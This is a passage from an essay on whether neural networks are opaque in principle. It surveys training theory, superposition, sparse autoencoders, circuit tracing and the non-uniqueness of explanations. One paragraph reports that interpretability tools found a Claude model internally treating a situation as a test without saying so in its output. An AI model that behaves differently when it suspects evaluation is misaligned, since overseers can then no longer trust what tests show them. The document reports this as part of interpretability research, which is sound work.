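Another empirical law concerns the curvature of the loss. Suppose the loss is ½·a·w², where a is the curvature. The gradient is a·w, so each step of gradient descent with step size η multiplies w by 1 − ηa. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with a curvature of 20. With a step size of 0.09, each step multiplies w by −0.8, and w shrinks towards 0. With 0.11, each step multiplies w by −1.2, and w swings ever more widely from side to side. In general, w diverges when the curvature exceeds 2/η.

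The sharpness of a network's loss is its curvature in the direction where it curves most. Cohen and colleagues found that during training the sharpness usually rises to about 2/η, where η is the step size, and then hovers there. With a step size of 0.01, for example, it hovers around 200. One would expect training to fail once the sharpness passed 2/η, but the loss keeps falling in the long run, though it goes up and down over short periods.

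Alex Damian and colleagues later explained why training doesn't fail. The swings push the weights towards regions with less curvature. A simple case is a loss of ½·s·x², where both s and x are weights. The curvature in the x direction is s, and the gradient with respect to s is ½x². So gradient descent reduces s whenever x is swinging, and reduces it faster when the swings are wider.

*Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into an equation that accurately predicts the smoothed path of the weights in a range of networks. But nobody has explained why the sharpness rises. The equation also covers only training that uses every example at each step, which is rare in practice.

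Developers have to choose settings such as the step size before training, and the best choice may depend on the size of the network. Suppose every incoming number is 1 and a training step raises each of a unit's weights by 0.001. The unit's total rises by 0.1 with 100 inputs, but by 10 with 10,000. A step that suits a narrow network could therefore be too large for a wide one. Theorists have worked out how to adjust the steps and starting weights so that the best basic step size stays nearly constant as networks get wider. Developers can then find it on a small, cheap model and use it for a large one. Simon and colleagues admit that the theory, which assumes very wide networks, doesn't fully explain why this works so well at practical widths.

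Different networks often end up behaving alike. For example, image generators with different designs can produce almost identical pictures if they start from the same random noise. Networks trained on images and networks trained on text also seem to develop increasingly similar internal patterns as they improve, though this depends on how researchers measure similarity. If the details of a network's design matter so little, a simple explanation may cover many networks.

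These fragments are promising, but Simon and colleagues don't present them as a finished theory. They say theory still plays little role in the everyday training of networks.

### Objections and critics

Simon and colleagues respond to several objections. One is that theorists have been trying for decades and should have succeeded by now. They reply that very successful networks are recent, that experiments are quick and cheap, and that major sciences have usually taken decades to develop. Another objection is that theorists can only solve networks far simpler than today's language models. They accept that a theory of those models will take a long time, but point out that theories of small parts of the problem, such as how to choose the step size, are already useful.

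Simon and colleagues say that researchers need theories of both networks and data, while others think they need only a theory of data. The random-label experiment supports Simon and colleagues, because changing only the labels stopped the networks from generalizing.

They are less convincing when they reply to the objection that AI will understand itself before people do. They think an AI working alone is unlikely to solve the problem suddenly, but it is harder to be confident of that now that AI systems are finding proofs that had eluded mathematicians. However, they also argue that people will need a theory they can follow to oversee AI. Machine-checked proofs strengthen that argument, because they show that people can be sure of a result well before they understand it.

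*The paper that killed deep learning theory*, a post on the Alignment Forum, tells the history of the random-label experiment. In the comments, its author complains that the ambitions of learning mechanics have shrunk so far that it is no longer interesting. Another commenter compares the field to physics before the Second World War, when theories could explain only part of what happens in the sun. The author replies that physicists at least knew what the sun was made of and how it produced energy, while deep learning theorists have only rudimentary ideas about how training produces capable systems. After reading more about infinitely wide networks, the author became slightly more positive.

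The complaint about ambition seems fair, but it is no reason to think a better theory is impossible. Physicists in 1900 didn't know how the sun produced energy either, but they had worked it out by 1939.

### "Not opacity, but complexity"

Simon and colleagues write that the central challenge is "not opacity, but complexity". Researchers know the network's design, data and training rule, and can record every weight and gradient. Imbue (2026), an AI company where Simon works, called this machinery "in principle, legible" when it announced the paper. This appears to directly contradict Wood and Rebera, who call nearly all such systems opaque in principle.

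Much of the disagreement is about what "opacity" means. Simon and colleagues use it to mean that something is hidden. In the broader sense of a barrier to knowing or understanding, opacity can also come from complexity, which Mann and colleagues include in their list of causes. For example, someone can have every number from a training run and still not know why the network generalizes.

Their point does rule out one explanation, that the training process contains something nobody can observe. But developers don't necessarily record everything they could. A network with 100 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes, so saving it after each of a million steps would take 200 million gigabytes. Developers usually keep only occasional copies, and a company may keep its training data secret, so much of the process may still be hidden from outsiders.

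### What a finished theory would explain

A successful learning mechanics might predict how much a network's accuracy would improve with more data, which patterns it would learn first, and which step sizes would work. It would also explain why networks generalize from real photographs but not from random labels. Simon and colleagues do not want it to describe everything, and they compare a theory with no simplification to a map as large as the world.

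Such a theory would probably not explain why one network gave one particular answer. Suppose someone trains the digit classifier from the first section twice, with different random starting weights, and both versions are right 97% of the time. They could still disagree on up to 6% of the images. A law that predicts only accuracy would predict the same result for both, so it couldn't explain why one version recognised a certain 7 and the other took it for a 1.

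Some theories describe averages, while the equation for the smoothed path of training follows one particular network. But even a perfect prediction of that network's final weights would not explain its answer, because anyone who has the trained network already has those weights and still has to work out what they do. A theory of training could help indirectly by predicting what kinds of internal patterns to look for, but researchers would still have to find them in the network.

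The lack of a theory of generalization reflects the limits of present knowledge. Researchers can describe what the theory would have to predict, they already have parts of it, and no known theorem rules it out. The "no free lunch" theorem only implies that a theory must include facts about real data, because it shows that no learning method can generalize well on every possible kind of data. The undecidable learning problem of Ben-David and colleagues doesn't rule out a theory either, because it depends on infinitely precise numbers that computers don't use.

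Human capacity could still be a barrier if every accurate description of real data were too long for a person to take in. Nobody can write a short formula that distinguishes cats from dogs by their pixels, which is why people train networks to do it. But predicting how learning progresses may require much less than a full description of the data. Cagnetta and colleagues needed only two numbers to predict how quickly their models would improve with more text.

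## What can be read from the layers of a neural network

A theory of training might predict how accurate a network will be, but finding out why the network gave a particular answer requires looking at its layers. Wood and Rebera's second reason is that humans cannot fully identify what these layers mean or how they connect to the task. However, the owner of the digit classifier from the first section can print all 512 intermediate numbers it computes for any image.

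A printout of a layer's numbers doesn't show what each number means or how it affects the final answer. A researcher can know one without the other. They might know that a number rises when the image contains a closed loop, even though it has no effect on the answer, or that a number pushes the answer towards 8, but not what in the image it responds to.

### Opacity of inference and opacity of training

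Søgaard calls a network inference-opaque if experts who inspect it cannot say why, in general, it gives a certain output for a certain input, and training-opaque if they cannot say how its weights resulted from its training data. Similarly, a doctor can justify a cancer diagnosis by pointing to a patch on an X-ray or by mentioning earlier patients with the same symptoms.

Søgaard then asks which common properties of networks are enough to make a model opaque. The test starts with a model that everyone finds transparent, such as a short flowchart of yes-or-no questions, and adds one property at a time.

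| Property | What it means | Enough for inference-opacity? | Enough for training-opacity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Very many weights | Yes | No |
| Continuity | Quantities that vary smoothly | No | No |
| Nonlinearity | More than weighted sums | No | No |
| Instrumentality | Hidden units without a defined meaning | No | No |
| Incrementality | Learning from small batches, in an order that affects the result | No | Yes |

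No one could follow a flowchart with a million nested questions, so size alone can make a model inference-opaque. A short flowchart is clear even if it asks about a hidden quantity such as mass, calculated as volume times density. Søgaard concludes that hidden quantities make a model opaque only if they combine too many inputs.

This is awkward for Wood and Rebera, who cite Søgaard in support. If units without a defined meaning are not enough for opacity, their second reason rests only on the number of parts, which they classify as a source of opacity in practice.

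The mass example is too easy, however, because people already have the concept of mass. If the flowchart asked about a quantity that matched no known concept, a reader could follow every step without seeing why the questions were good. Size makes a network opaque only if the network has no short and accurate summary. A network with a billion weights that all equal 1, for example, just adds up its inputs. Søgaard comes close to this view by comparing explanations of networks to summaries of a book, which leave out more as they get shorter. Researchers can sometimes delete 19 of every 20 weights with little loss of performance, but a network with a million weights would still have 50,000 left.

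Training-opacity can affect even a network with two weights. Suppose one weight starts at 0 and moves halfway towards the target of each training example. If the targets are 1 and then 3, it moves to 0.5 and then to 1.75. In the opposite order, it moves to 1.5 and then to 1.25. With millions of examples, nobody could work out the order from the final weights. This opacity comes from missing records, so developers can prevent it by saving the order, though the saved history might still be too long to follow.

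### Superposition

Researchers often can't read a layer one unit at a time, by collecting the inputs that make each unit respond most strongly and looking for what they have in common, because some units respond to unrelated things. These units are called polysemantic. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) describes the best-known example, a unit in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars.

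The leading explanation has been superposition, which means that a network represents more features than it has units and so has to spread each feature over several units. Suppose a layer has two units but must keep track of three topics in a text: dogs, money and rain. It can give each topic a direction, with equal angles of 120 degrees between them:

- dogs: (1, 0)
- money: (−0.5, 0.87)
- rain: (−0.5, −0.87)

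If a text mentions several topics, the layer stores the sum of their directions. To read a topic, a later layer multiplies the stored numbers by the topic's direction, entry by entry, and adds the results. The same calculation gives the overlap between two directions. For dogs and money, the overlap is 1 × (−0.5) + 0 × 0.87 = −0.5, and the other two pairs also overlap by −0.5.

| Topics in the text | Stored numbers | Reading for dogs | Reading for money | Reading for rain |
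|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Money | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Dogs and money | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the later layer replaces negative readings with 0, it gets exactly the right answer whenever a text has one topic. With two topics, both readings drop to half strength. With three, the earlier layer stores the same numbers as for a text about none of them. The scheme works only if topics rarely occur together. If each topic appears independently in 1% of texts, two or more appear together in about 3 texts out of 10,000. If each appears independently in half of all texts, two or more appear together in half of all texts.

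The first unit reacts to all three topics. The second rises for money, falls for rain and does not change for dogs. Neither unit stands for one topic, yet the layer as a whole usually records the topic perfectly. In a layer with 1,000 units, two randomly chosen directions typically overlap by only about 0.03, so the layer can store far more than 1,000 features with little interference.

### How a sparse autoencoder separates features

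If a layer stores features in this way, researchers have to find the directions without knowing the features in advance. They can train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to do this:

1. They run the original network on many inputs and record the layer's numbers, x, each time.
2. The autoencoder turns x into a much longer list of feature strengths, a₁, a₂ and so on, none of them negative.
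3. It multiplies each strength by that feature's direction, dᵢ, which has length 1, and adds the results to get a reconstruction, x̂ = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + ….
4. Training adjusts the autoencoder's weights, including the directions, to reduce |x − x̂|² + λ·(a₁ + a₂ + …).

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstructions, and the second penalises using many features at once. The researchers choose λ to set the balance between them.

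The second term leads the autoencoder to the right directions. For the text about money, the layer stores (−0.5, 0.87). An autoencoder whose directions ran along the two units would need strengths of 0.5 and 0.87, or 1.37 in total. One with a direction for money needs a single feature with a strength of 1. Both reconstruct the stored values perfectly, but the second term is smaller for the autoencoder with the money direction.

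To label a feature, researchers read the texts in which it is strongest. In 2023, researchers at Anthropic split a layer of 512 units into more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. A human judge rated the features much easier to interpret than the units, without knowing which were which.

The labels can still be wrong. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) studied features that a language model uses for addition. One feature responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, but example texts had led them to think it stood for sums ending in 5. They caught the mistake because they could test the feature on every sum in a fixed range. Nobody can list every request that a model should refuse, so similar mistakes about features for harmful requests would be much harder to notice.

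### Tracing an answer

A list of active features shows what a layer represents but not how the model gets from one feature to the next. To trace these steps, Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. A typical layer of a language model has an attention part, which moves information between the tokens of a text, and a feed-forward part, which works like the small networks in the first section. The transcoder takes the feed-forward part's input and predicts its output, using only a few active features at a time. Each feature can also contribute to the outputs of later layers.

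The researchers then build an attribution graph, a diagram of how features influence one another on a single prompt. They run the model, record the active features, and add "error nodes" for everything the features fail to reproduce. They also hold fixed where attention moves information. After that, each direct influence is a simple product:

contribution = strength of the earlier feature × weight of its connection to the later one

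If a feature for Texas had a strength of 2 and a connection of 0.5 to a feature for Austin, it would add 1 to the Austin feature's total. The Austin feature becomes active if the sum of all such contributions passes a threshold. A graph of a short prompt can have millions of connections, so a program removes nodes that hardly affect the answer. This usually leaves about a tenth of the nodes and loses around 20% of the explanation. People then group features with similar meanings by hand.

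*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. Asked to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model correctly answered Austin. It could have memorised this answer or worked it out in two steps. The graph showed a route from Dallas to Texas and from there, together with features for capitals, to Austin, as well as a direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin.

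An attribution graph describes the substitute features, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it on the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, it gave answers that weren't capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features, found using a prompt about Oakland, the answer changed to Sacramento. This result would be hard to explain unless the model used a representation of the state.

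Lindsey and colleagues also studied how the model wrote the second line of a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active before the model began the second line. Suppressing the "rabbit" features made the model write a different line that ended naturally in "habit". They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The model may not always plan ahead, or the transcoder may not have captured some of the features.

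Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen report that other groups have since rebuilt the method for models anyone can download, such as Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. Outsiders can therefore check this kind of result without Anthropic's permission.

### How much the graphs explain

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose the prompts themselves, and even the successful graphs captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing, so the estimate does not mean that they understood a quarter of the model.

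Ameisen and colleagues measured the gap more directly, using Claude 3.5 Haiku and a smaller research model with 18 layers.

| | Research model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features in the largest transcoder | 10 million | 30 million |
| Average number active per token | 88 | 235 |
| Reconstruction error | 11.5% | 21.7% |

A transcoder can reproduce activity accurately through features that nobody has interpreted, so an error of 21.7% doesn't mean that the researchers understood the other 78.3%. Small errors also build up over many layers. When the transcoder replaced all the feed-forward parts of the research model, the most likely next token stayed the same in only half of the cases. This test was demanding because it left out easy predictions, those in which the original model was at least 80% confident.

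Larger transcoders reduce the error, but the graphs still cannot explain why the model uses attention to move information, because they treat that movement as given. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly chose option B, 1945, when asked when the Second World War ended. The graph showed that it chose B because a feature marked that option as correct, but not how the model had recognised 1945 as the right year.

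Transcoders can also misrepresent a calculation. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tested them on a small logical network whose workings were known. The transcoder could replace a chain of steps with a sum of one-step shortcuts, which matched the network's behaviour but not its internal steps. The penalty on active features can encourage this, because a shortcut may need fewer of them. Experiments on the original model, such as swapping Texas for California, are therefore much more important than the graph alone.

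Lindsey and colleagues say that an accurate description of the model's mechanisms seems to require an "overwhelmingly large causal graph". This is some of the best evidence that limited human capacity is a barrier to understanding these models, but it is not conclusive, because the size of the graph depends on the pieces researchers build it from, and better pieces might make it much smaller.

### Were the units readable all along?

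In 2026 several researchers argued that the network's own units might be the better pieces. Cammarata, of the AI startup Goodfire, helped pioneer the study of single units in InceptionV1 and now thinks superposition was the wrong explanation for what happened there. According to the argument, which *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises from a report in MIT Technology Review, the unit that responded to cats and cars was detecting a V shape common to both. Cammarata also blames the network's design for overloading its later layers. Researchers had found almost no interpretable units in the last layer, but 99–100% were easy to interpret after ordinary design improvements that left the network's size and training data unchanged.

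Language models may be similar. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what a unit adds to a model's later calculations as well as what makes it respond. One unit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds to two seemingly unrelated inputs, a question about a password-cracking tool and one about the fourth Gospel. In both cases, the unit makes the model more likely to produce the word "John", as in John the Ripper and the Gospel of John. Shone and Dunlap found that a unit adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

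This result is weaker than it may sound, because a unit could still add unrelated concepts on different occasions. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that units can be described concisely and that people can predict when a unit will respond. But one of their examples is a unit for Colorado that occasionally concerns tornadoes instead, so its description has to cover both uses.

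Cammarata goes further and says that people can now understand most units in models with up to trillions of weights. *Media Monitor* quotes Christopher Potts of Stanford University, who calls the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety nonprofit, who says that researchers understand less than 0.01% of how top models work.

Both claims could be true if they are about different things. Someone might label every transistor in a processor without knowing what program it is running. Researchers would have a much better starting point with readable units, but they would still have to find out how millions of units work together.

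Whichever side of this dispute is right, a unit that looks meaningless is poor evidence that its layer is opaque in principle. If Cammarata is right, researchers struggled to read single units because of poor tools and unhelpful network designs. If superposition is the right explanation, the layer still contains the features, and autoencoders can recover many of them.

### Translating activity into words

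Other recent methods try to describe a layer's contents in words without tracing circuits. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) trains two copies of a language model together. One turns a list of numbers from inside the original model into a written description, and the other reconstructs the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, which is possible only if the description contains the relevant information.

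Anthropic used this method to examine its model Claude Opus 4.6 before release. The descriptions indicated that the model sometimes represented a situation as a test without mentioning this in its output, and other methods supported the finding. But the training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or easy to understand. A description might sound plausible and be wrong, or it might carry some of the information in word choices that a human reader would overlook.

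The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic introduced in July 2026, reads single concepts. A Jacobian is a table showing how much each later number in a network would change if each earlier number rose slightly. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, explain that the lens averages these tables over many positions in texts. The average gives a fixed formula for translating a layer's numbers into the words they tend to promote. Some positions add mostly noise, so Ayonrinde and Lindsey sorted the positions into groups and largely ignored the groups that gave poor readings. The new version finds intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably.

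The lens seems to reveal only a small part of what happens in a model. Anthropic's summary, relayed by RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, describes a small set of representations that Claude can report and use in reasoning, alongside much more automatic processing. Bergmann (2026), in *What Anthropic’s J-space research means for the future of AI*, points out that Anthropic drew an analogy with a theory of conscious thought and did not claim that Claude is conscious.

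These partial methods have become more important to the companies that use them. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand its models' mechanisms completely. Lindsey said in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that the team had shifted towards work likely to help with safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had already moved away from ambitious reverse engineering, as *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explained in December 2025. Lindsey's reasons include that misbehaviour by current models needs investigating and that newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. These are good reasons to want partial answers soon, but they don't show that complete understanding is impossible.

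### Concepts that people lack

Mann and colleagues' category of representations foreign to humans covers two situations. A network may store a familiar concept in an unfamiliar way, as in their example of a learned pattern that matches the human concept of a tree. Or the concept itself may be unfamiliar. As evidence, they cite some image classifiers that respond to subtle patterns that mean nothing to people.

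Nearly all the successes so far involve familiar concepts, such as Texas, rhymes and the name John. This may be partly because researchers label a feature by looking for something they recognise in the inputs that activate it. A feature for a concept that nobody has would look meaningless or get the label of the nearest familiar concept.

Sometimes people already have the concepts but have missed a connection between them. *A technical primer on mechanistic interpretability* mentions that researchers who looked inside a model for detecting Alzheimer's disease identified a new class of biomarkers, which are measurable signs of a disease. Doctors can understand a new biomarker without new concepts if they can already describe what it measures.

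A study of the chess program AlphaZero is a better test of whether people can learn new concepts from a network. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without human games to copy. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Lisa Schut and colleagues searched its layers for concepts that might be new to people.

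They began by comparing the moves AlphaZero preferred in a position with worse alternatives it had considered. They recorded the numbers in a layer for both, and searched for a direction v such that

v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻

where z⁺ stands for the layer's numbers along the preferred line of play, z⁻ for those along the worse one, and the dot for the same multiply-and-add calculation as in the example with three topics. A direction that satisfies this in many positions may represent an idea that guides AlphaZero's choices.

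Most of these directions may not be new or useful, so the researchers applied two filters. They trained a weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated a concept, and kept the concept only if the weaker version then chose better moves in other positions of the same kind. They counted a concept as new if patterns from AlphaZero's games reconstructed its direction better than patterns from human games did.

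Four top grandmasters then tried to find the best moves in positions that illustrated the remaining concepts. After studying the moves AlphaZero would have played, they tried new positions based on the same concepts, and all four did better than before.

This is encouraging evidence that some of what a network has learned is new to experts but can be taught to them. The evidence is limited because the sample was only four people, and some of the improvement may have come from practice or from getting used to AlphaZero's style. The grandmasters also learned from examples rather than definitions, so they may have become better at finding the moves without being able to explain the concept.

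The experiment cannot show what share of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn, because the researchers had already discarded those that the student network failed to learn. A discarded concept might be too complicated for any person to learn, or it might have been learnable with better examples.

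## Whether a layer has one identifiable function

Even when researchers find a readable account of a layer, a different account may fit the evidence equally well. This suggests that perhaps no evidence, including any found later, could settle what the layer does, because no single answer is right.

### Two readings of a two-unit network

The two-input network from the first section has two readings. Its hidden units are h1 = max(0, x1 + x2) and h2 = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1), and its output is h1 − 2·h2. On one reading, the network counts how many inputs are 1 and subtracts twice their AND, which is 1 only if both inputs are 1. On the other, it computes OR minus AND, because h1 − h2 equals OR, which is 1 if at least one input is 1, and the output can be written as (h1 − h2) − h2.

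Both readings are right for all four inputs, so we can't choose between them by looking at the outputs. We can't choose by changing the hidden units either. Suppose both inputs are 1, so that h1 is 2 and h2 is 1.

- On the counting reading, setting AND to 0 and leaving the count at 2 should give an output of 2. With h1 at 2 and h2 at 0, the network does output 2.
- On the OR reading, setting AND to 0 and leaving OR at 1 should give an output of 1. To keep h1 − h2 at 1, the experimenter has to set h1 to 1 as well as h2 to 0, and the network does output 1.

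Both predictions are correct because they are about different changes to the network. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, call such a change of variables a translation. The two readings describe the same facts, much as two coordinate systems can describe the same location.

People may still prefer one reading for a particular purpose. The counting reading makes it easier to predict what happens if unit h2 breaks, because it describes each unit as a separate part. The OR reading suits someone who wants to rebuild the network from logic gates.

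A third reading, "x1 without x2, or x2 without x1", is wrong. It gives the right output for all four inputs, but it requires the layer to record which input is on. The hidden units are 1 and 0 whichever one is on, so the layer has lost that information. A network can therefore have several correct readings, but not every reading that gives the right outputs is correct.

### Many circuits in one network

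In 2025 Maxime Méloux and colleagues asked whether only one explanation of a network meets the usual standards. According to *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), they used networks small enough to list every candidate explanation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) adds that the tasks were Boolean functions, which turn yes-or-no inputs into a yes-or-no output. Méloux and colleagues found several circuits that made no errors, several interpretations of a single circuit, and several algorithms that matched the causes and effects inside a single network.

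Some of this variety may come from redundancy. Suppose a network contains two copies of the two-input network and answers yes if either copy outputs 1. Each copy is a circuit that does the whole task. A researcher who disables one copy at a time will conclude that neither matters, while one who disables both and then restores one at a time will find that either is enough. The full explanation is that the network has two copies and needs only one. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites evidence of similar redundancy in the language model Llama-2 7B, where several pathways produce the answer at once.

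Different circuits can also match by coincidence. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that a model can have several circuits that share few connections but reproduce the same behaviour. The proof relies on the very large number of possible circuits. For example, if each of 30 connections adds between 0 and 1 to the score for an answer, there are about a billion subsets of those connections, each with a total between 0 and 30. If we divide that range into 30,000 equal intervals, at least one interval must contain the totals of more than 35,000 subsets. Unless the decision is extremely close, these subsets all lead to the same answer. For a task with many inputs, the totals have to agree on every input, which is much harder, but large models also have far more connections.

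*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* looked for alternative circuits in three families of language models. For each question, it tested every subset of the neurons that an analysis had picked out. Alternatives were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. This may be because many small changes can alter a low-confidence answer.

Other results suggest that the methods for finding circuits are unreliable. According to *Certified Circuits* (2026), replacing the example inputs with others that mean the same thing can produce a substantially different circuit. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven defensible choices in the analysis and found that the resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable. A company required to file such an explanation with a regulator might be able to choose the analysis that made its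 model look best.

However, circuits that behave differently are not equally good accounts of the same model, and further experiments can tell them apart. The difficulty of choosing between them comes from present methods and does not show that the question has no answer.

### Matching any algorithm to any network

Researchers often test whether a network uses a particular algorithm by copying internal values from its run on one input into its run on another. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) uses sentences in which Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi then gives it to someone. A model should continue with "Juana". One possible algorithm stores whether the giver was named first or second, then outputs the other name. If a model uses this algorithm, copying the stored value from a sentence where the first person is the giver should change the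 answer to "Kristi".

The fact may not be stored in a single unit, so researchers train an alignment map, a reversible formula that turns a layer's numbers into a new list with the fact in a known place. They swap that part of the list, convert the list back, and run the rest of the network. The score is how often the network's answer matches the one the algorithm predicts.

Sutter and colleagues prove that, under several conditions, any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that performs the task if the map can be arbitrarily complex. One condition is that every layer gives each input a different set of numbers. The map can then identify the original inputs from those numbers, compute what the algorithm would do with them, and choose new numbers that make the network produce that answer. The match then results from computation in the map, although the test attributes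 that computation to the network.

They also trained such maps on Pythia language models with between 31 million and 410 million weights. Only the two largest models had learned to name the right person. Yet the maps achieved perfect scores even on untrained models of every size, whose weights were still random. This result goes further than the theorem, which applies only to networks that can do the task.

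Philosophers have faced a similar problem. Geiger and colleagues recount an early proposal that a physical system carries out a computation if one can map its states onto the computation's states in the right order. "Triviality arguments" convinced many philosophers that this condition was too easy to satisfy.

The result shows that a perfect score on this test isn't enough to establish that a network uses the algorithm. It doesn't show that untrained networks use it, and they clearly don't, because they can't complete the sentences. The theorem also doesn't cover the two-input network, whose hidden layer gives the same numbers for the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1). No reversible map can recover the difference between those inputs, so the theorem doesn't support the wrong reading of that network.

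The maps also did badly when Sutter and colleagues tested them on names that had not appeared in training, which suggests that the maps had partly memorised the training names. Geiger and colleagues likewise think that questions about what a system computes are best studied in connection with prediction and generalisation.

Another reply is to allow only simple maps, such as linear ones, which use weighted sums. As the largest Pythia model learned the task, linear maps' scores rose roughly in step with its ability. But networks may store some information in more complicated ways that linear maps would miss. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how complicated a map should be.

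Linear maps can mislead too. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, give the example of a model that correctly uses "is" after both "the man" and "the woman". Suppose one number in a layer records gender but affects nothing, and a second number makes the verb plural if it is above 0:

- the man: (−1, −0.5)
- the woman: (1, −0.5)

A researcher looks for a feature along the diagonal direction (0.71, 0.71). Its value is about −1.06 for the man and 0.35 for the woman. Copying the woman's value into the sentence about the man adds 1 to both coordinates and gives (0, 0.5), so the model now writes "are". This makes gender seem to control whether the verb is plural, but the researcher's edit created that connection between two directions that are unrelated in the model.

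A plausible hypothesis can also pass the standard test but fail a further one. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a 1 from the units to the tens. Researchers had proposed that Llama-3.1-8B stores this carry as a separate variable. Sutter and colleagues used a linear map to find a feature that behaved like one. In the standard test, copying in the feature's value from a sum without a carry changed the answer from 91 to 81. But deleting the two dimensions that the map used reduced the model's accuracy on such sums only from 99.1% to 98.8%. This is strong evidence that the model did not rely on the supposed carry, though it is not conclusive, because models can sometimes compensate for missing parts.

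### Feature dictionaries that disagree

A sparse autoencoder, which splits a layer's activity into features, starts training from random weights. If the features it finds are the network's real parts, another run with different starting weights should find them again.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this on one layer of Pythia-160M. They trained two autoencoders, each with 32,768 features, on the same data in the same order. Each feature has one direction for detecting it and another for rebuilding the layer's numbers. They paired the features of one autoencoder with those of the other, once for each kind of direction, to make the pairs as similar as possible overall. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a similarity of at least 0.7 out of 1.

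Only 42% of the features were shared. For a larger autoencoder on Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features, the figure was 30%. With nine autoencoders on the Pythia layer, about 35% of a typical autoencoder's features appeared in none of the others. Many of these were easy to interpret, such as one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary of features is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a complete list of what the model uses.

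There is strong evidence that lists of features are incomplete, but two incomplete lists need not contradict each other. A feature for court citations may be real even if another run missed it. How much runs disagree also depends on the method. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap with longer training, smaller dictionaries and an older type of autoencoder. In *Position*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) reached an average similarity of 0.80 between runs by choosing the design carefully. This measure differs from the share of matching features, so the result doesn't directly contradict the lower figures.

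Two runs can also describe the same thing with different directions. The three topics in the previous section had directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees. Another run might produce directions at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. No direction in one set overlaps with any in the other by more than 0.5, so by Paulo and Belrose's standard the runs share no directions. But both sets can reconstruct any point in the same plane.

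This seems to be part of what happens in practice. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found that the features that reappear across runs carry most of the information needed to reconstruct a layer and predict the model's output. The other features matter little individually and mostly respond to rare surface patterns in text. Together, however, they reflect groups of directions that reappear across runs but are divided up differently in each one.

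Even a fixed dictionary can leave a choice. Suppose a layer has three units and its dictionary contains four features:

- a = (1, 0, 0)
- b = (0, 1, 0)
- c = (0.5, 0.5, 0.71)
- d = (0.5, 0.5, −0.71)

The activity (1, 1, 0) is then equal to both a + b and c + d. Each description uses two features at full strength, so the autoencoder's penalty on active features is the same for both. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that this kind of ambiguity can arise even if every run finds the same dictionary. They also prove that it nearly disappears under certain conditions, chiefly that the combinations of features that occur are different enough from one another. Their redesigned autoencoder was more stable than the standard one and reconstructed the layer more accurately.

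Much of the disagreement between dictionaries therefore comes from the limits of present knowledge, and better tools are already reducing it. Agreement between runs would not prove that the model uses those features, since every run could make the same mistake. To test that, researchers would still have to change the features in the original model and see what happens.

### The cost of finding the smallest circuit

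A good explanation may exist but take too much computation to find. A layer with 512 units has 2^512, or about 10^154, subsets of units, so nobody could test them all. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied whether a cleverer method could avoid an exhaustive search.

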